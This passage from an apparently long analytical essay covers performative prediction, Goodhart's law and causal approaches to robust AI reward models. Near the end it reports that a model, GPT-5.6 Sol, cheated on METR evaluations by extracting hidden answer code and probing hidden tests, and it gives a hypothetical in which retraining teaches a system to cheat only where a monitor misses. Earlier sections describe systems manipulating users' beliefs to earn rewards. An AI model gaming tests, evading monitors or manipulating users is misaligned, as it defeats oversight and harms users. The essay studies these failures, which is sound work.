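Starting from zero, the engineers choose 10, then 12.5, 13.1 and 13.3. The process settles where m = 10 + 0.25m, at 13.3. But if they allow for the effect of m on z, the average loss is

m²/2 − (10 + 0.25m)m = 0.25m² − 10m,

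which is lowest at m = 20.

| | Videos per day | Cents earned per video | Daily profit in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training round | 10 | 12.5 | 75 |
| Stable | 13.3 | 13.3 | 88.9 |
| Optimal | 20 | 15 | 100 |

At the optimum of 20 videos, the engineers' choice would look like a mistake in the app's data. Each video earns 15 cents, so retraining would lower the number to 15 videos, and further rounds would bring it back to 13.3. If videos still earned 13.3 cents each, showing 20 of them would cut the profit from 88.9 cents to 66.7. The change in users' habits adds 33.3 cents, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this extra source of profit "steering".

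The gap between 13.3 and 20 also depends on the choice of loss function. An engineer might use the squared error (z − m)²/2 instead of m²/2 − zm. The two differ by z²/2, which m cannot affect when the data are fixed, so both lead to the same model. When m affects z, their optimal models differ. If the spread in z stays the same, the optimal model under squared error is also 13.3, so the gap disappears.

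Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < c/b.

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the most they can shift, on average, for each unit of change in the model. c measures how sharply the loss curves upward on either side of its minimum, and b limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change. In the example, b and c are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round of retraining removes at least three quarters of the remaining distance. With ε at 1.2, the engineers would choose 10, then 22, then 36, and never settle.

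Potato farmers who each year expect last year's price are retraining in this sense. Price swings shrink over time if supply responds to price less strongly than demand does, and grow if it responds more strongly.

The other conditions matter as much as the size of ε. A navigation app might send all its users to whichever of two roads was quieter yesterday. The slightest difference in traffic can switch its choice, so traffic can alternate between the roads forever even if the app influences few drivers. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the loss is a straight line and retraining fails for any positive ε. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the assumptions fails. A large neural network does not meet the curvature condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for language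 models, though they may still converge in practice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that models trained partly on their own output converge if that output makes up a small enough share of the data.

Retraining can also converge to a stable model that is far from the optimal one. If ε rises to 0.6 in the video example, retraining converges to 25 videos, even though profit keeps rising with every video added. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/c apart, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. If ε is 0.25 and the company is limited to 20 videos a day, L is 20 and the bound is 10, compared with an actual distance of 6.7.

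### Accurate predictions that harm people

The calculation of 13.3 and 20 never used any information about what is good for users. If they sleep properly only when they watch fewer than 8 videos a day, the stable app is bad for them and the optimal one is worse. (Where a system changes what people want as well as what they do, it is even less clear what would count as good for them.)

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes medical models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain injury die despite full treatment, and that doctors withdraw treatment whenever the predicted risk is above 50%. If the model predicts a 60% risk for these patients, doctors withdraw treatment and all of them die. Retraining raises the prediction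 to 100%, which is stable. This prediction is also optimal if the loss measures accuracy, because its error is zero, even though 40% of the patients would have survived with full treatment.

Their opposite case is a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Suppose 30% of a group would return without follow-up care and 10% with it, and the hospital offers follow-up when the predicted risk is above 20%. The first prediction, 30%, triggers follow-up, and only 10% return, so the model looks inaccurate even though it was useful. If an engineer retrains it on this result, it will predict 10%, the hospital will stop the follow-up, and the rate will go back to 30%.

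Perdomo shows that a prediction can be correct on average in every group and still have the highest possible performative risk. For the first bank, the correct forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of zero leaves the chance of failure at 20%, while a forecast of 100% raises it to 80%, and both have an expected squared error of 0.20.

Training an AI system to minimise this error would therefore give it a reason to publish a false forecast, but no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this incentive in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider using a stop-gradient as a remedy for an AI system that only answers questions. A stop-gradient makes the training calculation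 ignore a forecast's effect on the outcome, so training moves the forecast toward 50%. This removes the reward for steering the outcome, but depositors would have been safer with the false forecast of zero.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the fault lies in the choice of loss. A hospital that wants patients to live can put survival into the loss in place of accuracy, and the optimal model will then be one that saves lives. This reply is sound but incomplete. The hospital needs to know how many patients would survive with treatment, and its records no longer show this once doctors have stopped treating those patients. Whoever writes the loss must also decide what else to count, such as suffering or harm to other patients, which brings back the problem of finding a good proxy.

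### Current work and its critics

Most researchers still aim for stable models, because engineers can reach them by retraining without knowing D(m). Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, ask how precisely a company can estimate a stable model from limited data. A sampling error in one round changes the model, which changes the data for the next round. In the video example, a quarter of each error carries over, and the eventual standard error is only about 3% larger than the one calculated from a single round's data. If nine tenths carried over, it would be 2.3 times as large as the single-round figure. In their experiment with a router, a program that selects which language-model responses to sample and then learns from the results, conventional confidence regions also understated the uncertainty and often missed the stable router.

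In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a conflict between changing a population and learning about it. They use German employment records from 1975 to 2017. In their example, a job centre in Bavaria offers training to people whose risk of long-term unemployment is high according to a model, and the authorities want to know whether the model would work in the rest of Germany. The more people the centre trains, the weaker the guarantee on the model's accuracy elsewhere. In the worst case, people's reactions to the predictions make them come true in the sample but prove them wrong in the wider population. The guarantees are upper limits on the error, so actual errors may be much smaller.

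De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to the search for an equilibrium. They argue that influence is the normal condition of any model in use, and call for "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". In their view, an office should judge a model by its effects, compared with what the office does now, and the people affected should decide which effects to aim for. They point to systems that predict which police officers are at risk of serious misconduct or other adverse events. Such a system is meant to change the behaviour of officers and supervisors, so a forecast that comes true would be a failure.

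Their test would have detected the problem with the mortality model, which passes every test of stability and accuracy. The test is less helpful before deployment, when an office has to choose among models that nobody has tried. To choose, the office needs an estimate of D(m), just as a government considering a new tax needs to estimate how people will respond.

D(m) may itself change, however. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Rodemann and colleagues let the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model, but they keep the form of that dependence fixed. Users who know that an app retrains every week might skip videos they enjoy to influence what it shows them next month. They would then be responding to the company's rule for retraining, and data gathered under weekly retraining would be a poor guide to their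 behaviour under another rule.

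## The case that causal models can protect an AI objective

Structural economists dealt with unstable relations by looking for the underlying behaviour that policy does not change. Some AI researchers recommend the same approach for training a system on a proxy. They advise the designer to find out what causes the result she wants and reward that, because a cause should keep producing its effect after people and machines start to pursue the reward.

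AI companies are better placed than economists to follow this advice because they can run experiments. An AI company can take one answer, add a flattering sentence, and show both versions to a thousand raters within a week. A central bank could not rerun 1971 with the banks' cartel still in place.

### Observing and intervening

A demographer who sees sales of wedding rings fall can expect fewer births, but a government that restricts the sales cannot. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose notation most of this research uses, separates the two cases by writing

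P(births | sales = low) and P(births | do(sales = low)).

The first is the chance of a birth in years when sales happen to be low, and the second is the chance when someone sets sales low from outside. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, listing its direct causes. To predict the effect of an intervention, an analyst replaces the equation for the variable she sets and leaves the others unchanged. She assumes that those other equations still hold after the change, a property Haavelmo called autonomy.

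*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the distinction to sort the ways a proxy can fail. Two of the four categories cover the problems that Gao and colleagues found in reward models, noise in the proxy and answers unlike its training data. The other two are "adversarial Goodhart", in which someone with different aims exploits the proxy, and "causal Goodhart", in which the designer's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

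Causal Goodhart can happen when someone intervenes on a step between the goal and the metric, on the metric itself, or on a shared cause of both. A doctor who brings down a fever with paracetamol intervenes on a step in between, so the thermometer reading improves but the infection stays as it was. If he dips the thermometer in cold water, he manipulates the metric itself. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills intervenes on a shared cause. Pupils do better on two different tests, but a score on one becomes a poorer guide to the score on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the goal may still improve when the cause is shared, although pushing the metric further can be counterproductive.

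### A homework rule that rewards padding

Suppose that a teacher wants her pupils to learn, and that

learning = 2 × study,
homework = study + padding.

Last year no pupils padded their homework, so homework equalled study and the rule "learning = 2 × homework" fitted every pupil perfectly. This year the teacher rewards pupils according to the rule, and one of them adds three units of padding.

| Change | Homework | Predicted learning | Actual learning |
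|---|---|---|---|
| Three more units of study | +3 | +6 | +6 |
| Three units of padding | +3 | +6 | 0 |

Both original equations are still true. The 2 in the first equation is a structural parameter, and a teacher who knows the equations can protect her objective by rewarding homework minus padding. This requires a measure of padding that pupils cannot manipulate.

The teacher could not have foreseen the problem from last year's records, however many pupils they covered, because no pupil had padded. The wheat farmers' subsidies raised the same difficulty, and the remedy there was also data from a second regime. If some pupils had padded and the teacher had recorded how much, she would have found that learning equals 2 × homework − 2 × padding. If they had padded without her knowledge, she would have noticed only a weaker relation between homework and learning. If padding varied as much as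 study and was unrelated to it, the fitted slope would be 1. Three units of padding would then raise predicted learning by three, so padding would still be rewarded, but less.

### Incentives for real improvement

Whether pupils pad depends on how much effort it saves them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study choices of this kind. A person with features x, such as a job applicant with a certain work history, faces a scoring rule f. She can change her features by an amount a, at a cost c, and she chooses the change that maximises

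f(x + a) − c(a; x).

By their definition, the rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise their true quality on average, and gaming otherwise.

In their main example, a software company scores applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing more will become better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if good engineers just tend to contribute more. The company's records may look the same in both cases.

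Miller and colleagues show that using only causes is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a rule to be safe. A rule based on a symptom can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom includes changing its cause. In the homework example, suppose each unit of homework earns the pupil 4 points, s extra units of study take effort equivalent to 2s² points, and p units of padding take effort equivalent to ⅔p² points. He does best by adding one unit of study and three of padding, which raises predicted learning by 8 and actual learning by 2. The teacher's rule overstates the gain fourfold but still increases learning. To know this in advance, she would need to know how much effort study and padding take him, as well as the causal structure.

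Their central theorem shows that reliably designing good incentives is at least as hard as finding the causes. Suppose a researcher knows which variables are directly linked but not which way causation runs. She also has a machine that designs a rule to encourage improvement whenever such a rule exists, and reports failure otherwise. To find out whether contributions cause skill, she requests a rule that will raise skill when applicants can change only their contributions. If the machine produces one, contributions cause skill, and if it reports failure, skill causes contributions. She can find the direction of every link this way, with one request per link.

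The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average value of its effect. The assumption holds in a broad class of models in which causes combine with independent noise, but it would fail for a teaching method that helps half the pupils and harms the other half by the same amount.

The theorem does not rule out good incentives. Miller and colleagues say the only barriers are the usual ones in causal inference. A company may also guess correctly that contributions build skill. But past data alone generally cannot reveal the direction of causation. A designer who wants a method that works in general therefore needs experiments, which can reveal it, or assumptions that take their place.

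### Removing the incentive to change the user

A designer may know the causes and still not want an AI system to use all of them. For example, a video app can earn more by making its users more predictable. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, developed a way to detect such incentives from a graph. The graph has separate kinds of node for the system's decisions, its rewards and everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. A designer can use it to identify which variables the system may have an incentive to observe or to control. The system may have an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from a decision through that variable to a reward. If the path runs from a recommendation through the user's tastes to clicks, the system can gain by changing those tastes.

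Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the system as if that path did not exist. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate with bad results. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few designers would want to specify which beliefs the system should promote. Let Z be the delicate variables and let ā be a default action. The system chooses the action a that maximises

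expected reward(a, Z(ā)),

where Z(ā) is the value that Z would have had under the default action. The system gets no credit for any gain that comes from changing Z.

In a small test, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short one earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent does take the short path, because it adapts to changes in Z (here, the person's position) but has no reason to cause them.

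In the video app example, the result depends heavily on the default. A company that takes advantage of its users' viewing habit shows them 20 videos a day. If it treats the habit as delicate and takes "show nothing" as the default, it must value each video at the 10 cents it earns before any habit has formed, and its best choice is 10 videos a day. If it holds the habit at its current level whenever it retrains, it ends up showing 13.3, the same number as with the stable model. Both versions remove the reward for building the habit, but the habit still forms, and even 10 videos a day is too many for users who sleep properly only below 8.

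Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. The team tested the method in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and it added less than 15% to training time. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the service chose articles at random.

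The objective is also hard to calculate outside a simulation. A good recommendation today makes a user more likely to return tomorrow. Her return directly adds clicks, and it also exposes her to articles that change her tastes and therefore her later clicks. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to observe what she clicks after returning while her tastes develop as if she had stayed away. Farquhar and colleagues say that when decisions have more than one step, no experiment can identify the effect without further assumptions. A designer must also decide which variables are delicate, a choice Farquhar and colleagues regard as a complicated ethical question.

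### Reward models that disregard length and flattery

Most recent work applies causal ideas to the reward model itself. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulation that shows why an ordinary reward model rewards padding. Users' engagement raises both the quality of an answer and its length. The reward model sees quality only through a noisy assessment, so length gives it extra information. If every source of variation in such a model has a variance of 1, the best prediction is

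quality = 0.6 × assessment + 0.2 × length.

Ten units of padding then raise the reward by 2 without improving the answer. The simulation's causal reward model removes the influence of length from the assessment before estimating its weight, and gives length a weight of about zero. With my numbers, the reward becomes 0.6 × assessment, which accounts for 66% of the variation in quality in the original data, compared with 70% for the full formula. A designer who picks the model that fits past data better will therefore pick the one that rewards padding.

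Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to remove such effects from real reward models. Ideally, a reward model would give an answer the same score at 50 words as at 100 if nothing else about it changed. Such pairs are hard to produce, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues use a weaker condition. They group answers by length, or by another feature they consider irrelevant, and penalise the reward model during training if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. Their "conditional" version makes this comparison separately for the answers that raters chose and those they rejected.

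They tested the method on flattery by adding "Yes, you are right." to one answer in each pair, choosing the better answer 80% of the time. After training a language model on each reward model, they sampled 50 answers to every test question and counted the questions for which all 50 answers contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Questions with the phrase in every answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
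| Causal, unconditional | 62.64% |
| Causal, conditional | 19.78% |

The difference between the two causal versions probably arises because the unconditional penalty discourages a score gap that comes from quality. Four-fifths of the answers with the phrase were the better ones, so even a perfect reward model would score them higher on average. The conditional penalty compares good answers only with other good answers, and among those a perfect model would give the same average score with or without the phrase.

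Results on other biases were less consistent. When Wang and colleagues trained models to classify restaurant reviews from data that linked praise to mentions of food, the conditional version raised accuracy from 71% to 99% on reviews that mentioned price. On film reviews, it reduced most of the biases but also lowered accuracy, which fell from 76% to 55% on reviews that did not mention acting, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

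The method also requires the designer to name the irrelevant feature in advance. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model to list what should matter in an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, and to rewrite answers so that one of these qualities becomes better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. To teach it to disregard everything else, they attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label the pairs as ties. For example, a polished answer about tax law and a clumsy one would tie if the question were how to boil an egg, because neither answers it.

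They compared their model, Crome, with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs in RewardBench, a standard test, for which each model identified the better answer. All the models are versions of Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, answers judged in pairs | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
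| Safety, in pairs | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning, in pairs | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| All categories, answers scored separately | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Difficult chat questions, scored separately | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |

Crome did best overall, but it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions when it scored each answer separately. It still led, by a smaller margin, when a weaker language model supplied the list of qualities and the rewrites, so its advantage does not depend entirely on a strong model's judgement.

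A high score on fixed pairs does not show that a reward model will withstand optimisation. Two other tests of Crome come closer to showing this. One changes the inputs but keeps their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text, and Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 such changes. In the other, each reward model picked the best of several answers and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 favoured Crome's pick over the ordinary model's for 28% of questions and the reverse for 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome's lead grew as selection became stronger, although 32 answers is mild selection compared with the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues reached.

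Two papers from 2026 try other designs. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* measures how well an answer matches the intention behind the question by trying to predict the question from the answer, and uses the result as an extra training signal. It reports accuracy 3.6% higher than an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model's on RewardBench. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues split the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the reward from only the first. Training also removes from the second part whatever helps a separate predictor guess raters' choices. They report better results than earlier methods on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

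This last design is appealing because nobody has to name the irrelevant features. But if raters have tended to choose long answers, length helps predict their choices, just as quality does. Training that removes everything predictive from the second part should therefore remove length too, and nothing in the raters' choices alone prevents length from ending up in the part that sets the reward. The reported improvement suggests that this does not always happen, but the design does not rule it out.

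A deeper difficulty is that none of these methods can determine which influences on raters' choices should be ignored. If raters enjoy flattery, flattery really does cause them to choose an answer. A company that showed them the same answer with and without a flattering sentence would measure that effect correctly, but could not conclude from the experiment that it should ignore the effect. Someone has to decide that raters' choices are biased in this respect before causal methods can enforce that decision. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from the irrelevant feature to the rater's choice because the feature does affect the choice, and they say in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true.

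### The steam governor

A designer who cannot draw the whole causal graph may still be able to tell when to stop optimising. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the Watt governor to explain how to judge a surrogate metric, one that stands in for the quantity of real interest. The governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Two weights spin with the engine, and when a lighter load makes it speed up, they swing outward and partly close the steam valve. The governor works because it matches the supply of steam to demand. Similarly, optimising a surrogate remains useful only while each improvement in it comes with a matching improvement in the target.

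The talk contrasts this matching with correlation, which people usually check but which can mislead. A good governor keeps the speed so steady that the engine's records would show almost no relation between load and speed, yet a change of load would alter the speed at once if someone disconnected the weights. Fort Knox's robbery record hides the effect of its guards in the same way.

Correlation can also make a surrogate look better than it is. In the earlier example of best-of-n sampling, true quality peaks when d, the distance from the original answers, is 2. If training ends at d = 3, the answers are still better than the original ones. A designer who compares the start of training with the end will therefore find that both the proxy score and quality have risen, even though every step after d = 2 made the answers worse.

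To notice this, she has to measure quality during training, each time she optimizes the proxy further. The teacher could do the same by giving a few pupils a surprise oral exam whenever she raises the reward for homework. That takes much less effort than working out every cause of learning. But it catches only harm that shows up quickly and in the pupils she tests, and she still needs a measure of learning that she trusts more than homework.

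### Relations that hold in every environment

Another approach uses differences between existing data sets instead of new experiments. A relation that reflects a cause should be the same wherever the data come from, while a coincidental one will probably vary. Suppose pupils at one school never pad their homework and pupils at another each add three units of padding. The rule "learning = 2 × homework" is perfect at the first school but predicts 6 too much at the second. The rule "learning = 2 × study" is right at both. An algorithm that looks for rules with the same best fit in every environment will reject the homework rule and keep the study rule, even without information about padding.

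In simulations, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* found that a predictor fitted in the usual way failed when the environment changed, while one that adjusted for causes kept working. The failure was worst where the misleading correlation in the training data was strongest. Srivastava and colleagues use a similar idea in Crome. They assume that if different people wrote and rated the answers, accuracy and relevance would affect the reward in the same way, but its correlations with length and formatting might change. An economist would call this assumption policy invariance.

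The main objection is that a few environments may not be enough to identify the causes. If neither school had any padding, the homework rule would pass the test as easily as the study rule. More than one misleading cue makes matters worse. Suppose the teachers also give a mark for neatness, equal to study plus polish, and that pupils at the second school add six units of polish along with their three units of padding. Then the rule

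learning = 2 × (2 × homework − neatness)

is exactly right at both schools, because the padding and the polish cancel out. It is also easier to exploit than the original rule. A pupil who pads without polishing raises his predicted learning by 4 for each unit of padding, instead of 2.

A third school, where pupils pad but do not polish, would expose this rule. With ten cues of this kind, the designer might need ten schools that inflate them in different proportions to rule out every combination. A reward model can draw on far more than ten features of a text. According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), a reward based on the wrong cause is accurate on its training data but fails in new situations. Combining several reward models seems to help but does not eliminate the problem, because models that learned from the same environments may well share the same mistake.

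Defenders of the approach can reply that AI designers need not wait for a convenient third school. They can create environments by rewriting answers, as Srivastava and colleagues do, and vary padding while holding polish fixed. This reply is strong when the designer can list the cues and change one without disturbing the others, but both take work. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that artificial rewrites and penalties for unstable relations often depend on outside annotation. Srivastava and colleagues found that paraphrasing an answer may accidentally alter its substance, which is one reason they preferred to attach answers to unrelated questions.

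A designer can also use failures to correct the reward model. If training raises the reward through a cue that nobody listed, such as confident phrasing, the new answers form an environment in which confidence has risen and quality has not. She can have people rate those answers, add the ratings to the data and fit the reward model again. She needs to rule out only the cues that training can exploit, which may be far fewer than all the features of a text. But she can combine the new ratings with the old ones only if the raters still judge as they did before. An intervention that changes their judgement can make even a correct causal model fail.

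## The case that AI objectives have no policy-invariant base

Structural economists can usually assume that households' patience stays the same when a central bank changes its rule. Sceptics doubt that AI companies have anything as stable to base their objectives on. A chatbot can change what its users want, its successes can change how carefully people check its work, and training changes the chatbot itself. If all of these change whenever a company trains or releases a system, the company has no counterpart to structural parameters like the wheat farmers' a and β.

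### Preferences that the system can change

In Lucas's examples, a new policy changes people's expectations but not their tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the tastes change too. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from rewards. At each step the system takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and the system receives a reward that depends on all three. To this they add a "cognitive state" θ, which covers whatever affects a person's judgement of the system, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ along with the rest of the world:

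chance of moving to s′ and θ′ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The same action can therefore earn different scores from the same person at different times.

Their main example is a system that can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a believer, and leaving him alone turns him back into his original self. At each step the two versions of Bob score the system's choices as follows:

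| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

A recommender system that learns from clicks collects the verdict of whichever Bob is present. The first conspiracy theory costs it 100 points and each later one earns 100, so over H steps it gets 100H − 200, compared with 10H for leaving him alone. Changing Bob pays as soon as there are three steps. Other ways of counting give other totals, shown here for ten steps:

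| Whose judgement counts | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Bob at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

The designer in this example already has everything a causal model could give her. She knows how each action changes Bob and how each version of him would judge it. The model lets her fill in the table, but it doesn't determine which row she should use.

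Most people would probably choose the first row, since they would see the believer's opinions as the result of manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has some energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for days when she is tired. Many people who side with the original Bob will side with the energetic Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong by these people's standards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this work that alignment is underdetermined until someone makes assumptions about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

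Always using the earliest preferences also causes problems. If Bob is already a believer when the company collects his ratings, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts away. Collecting new ratings will not help, because a believer asks for more of the same. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet, though being one would make him unhappy. A system that follows his first ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though, as a poet, he loses 10 points at every step. The result is the same if the objective judges actions by the preferences Derek would have had if the system had done nothing, much as the path-specific objectives do.

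The most cautious of the eight objectives they compare allows an action only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob but also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

A defender of causal models can argue that the two stories look alike only because the numbers omit facts such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but reply that designers will find it very hard to include everything that matters. Someone also has to decide, from outside the model, that truth matters here and Diana's irritation does not.

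Another suggestion is to keep the system uncertain about what people want. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes an assistant that cannot get a table at a full restaurant, persuades the user that he would rather eat somewhere else, and gets a thumbs up. Dragan recommends that a system maintain a range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one. This would help with a reward model that has seen only short answers, since the system would remain uncertain about very long ones. Dragan says it does not help if the feedback is systematically biased.

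Uncertainty about which version of Bob is the right judge does not protect him either. If the designer gives each version a 50% chance, showing Bob conspiracy theories for ten steps has an expected score of 0, while leaving him alone has an expected score of −450 because the believer objects so strongly to being left alone. She would need to be about 65% sure that the original Bob is the right judge before the system left him alone.

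These examples prove that such failures are possible. They don't measure how much real systems change people, and many objectives may be safe in practice. On Leamer's definition of "structural", a company needs only preferences that will stay the same after the change it is about to make. After a coding assistant's next update, the engineers who use it will still want programs that run. By Marschak's reasoning, the company doesn't need to know the rest of their preferences. This argument is strong for coding assistants but weaker for tutors, therapy chatbots and news feeds, which either aim to change people or can hardly avoid it.

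Small changes can add up, as Sims warned about a central bank's decisions. If each monthly update leads 2% of the users who still like detailed answers to prefer short ones, 38% of those who originally liked detailed answers will have switched after two years. A company that compares each update only with the previous one will never see a large change.

Economists also have to bring in values from outside their models, because no model of the economy can determine how much unemployment a government should accept in return for lower inflation. But they can usually judge a policy by tastes that the policy did not create. A company that relies on the believer's ratings judges its system by tastes that the system itself produced.

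### Advice that makes a correct model wrong

A causal model can be correct until someone acts on it. Mateusz's forum post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* distinguishes three reasons a causal model might fail. In a learning failure, the model was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right, but the world changed before anyone used it. In a "non-interference failure", it would have stayed right if the user had not acted on it, but the action had effects through channels the model left out.

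For example, an office might use an AI assistant that makes 10 mistakes a week. The staff catch 60% of them, so 4 get through. In a one-week trial, a better assistant makes only 5 mistakes, the staff again catch 60%, and 2 get through. The trial correctly shows that fewer mistakes by the assistant mean fewer mistakes in the finished work, so the manager adopts the new assistant. Over the following months, the staff find that it is nearly always right and check its work less carefully. Once they catch only 20% of its mistakes, 4 a week get through again.

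| | Mistakes made | Share caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| New assistant, during the trial | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| New assistant, after some months | 5 | 20% | 4 |

This is Lucas's argument in causal terms. The manager treated the share caught as fixed, but it depended on her own policy, as θ depended on λ in his equations. The experiment did not reveal this because it ended before the staff had learned anything from it.

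Mateusz also gives the best reply. Strictly speaking, intervening on a variable in a causal diagram can't change the diagram. If an intervention seems to break the diagram, the diagram was missing something, in this case an arrow from the assistant's error rate to the care that staff take. With that arrow added, the model is right both before and after the change. Lucas made the same repair when he replaced θ with θ(λ).

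The reply is correct, but it gives the manager little help in advance. Someone can blame any failure on an incomplete diagram, so no failure could count against the claim that a complete diagram exists. She needs to know which arrow is missing before she acts, and she cannot find this one in her old records if the error rate had never changed.

She can, however, run a longer trial in one department, whereas a central bank can rarely test a rule on one part of the country. If the department uses the new assistant for six months, its staff will have time to become less careful, and she will see the share of mistakes caught fall before she commits the whole office. Mateusz leaves this possibility aside because the post deals with people who learn only by observation and then act once. But even a long trial misses effects that appear only when everyone uses the assistant. For instance, if the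 trial department sends its work to colleagues who still check carefully, they will catch mistakes that nobody would catch once the whole office uses it.

### Systems that respond to their tests

So far it is people who have responded to the AI system. The system can also respond to the way people measure it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which by METR's definition means that it exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored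 these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals but would not show which scoring rule to use. The detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model on the same test software, although METR thinks the prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

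Lucas could hope to predict how a household would respond to a new tax because the household's tastes existed before the tax. An AI system has no such prior tastes, because training produces whatever tendencies it has. A developer who changes the reward therefore changes the system whose response she is trying to predict. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that AI has an equivalent of the farmers' a and β. Sol's results fit the argument but do not prove it, because METR's post doesn't identify what in Sol's training led it to cheat.

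Developers do have tools for AI systems that economists and governments don't have for people. A developer can run identical copies of a system on the same task a thousand times, change one word of the instructions, and read the system's chain of thought, which is the working it writes out before it answers. If she doesn't like what she finds, she can retrain the system.

But retraining is itself a change of policy, and its results can be hard to interpret. Suppose a system cheats on 20 tasks out of 100 and a monitor catches half of these. The developer then retrains the system, penalising every case the monitor catches.

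| | Tasks with cheating | Cases the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 | 10 |
| Afterwards, if the system no longer cheats | 0 | 0 |
| Afterwards, if it cheats only in ways the monitor misses | 10 | 0 |

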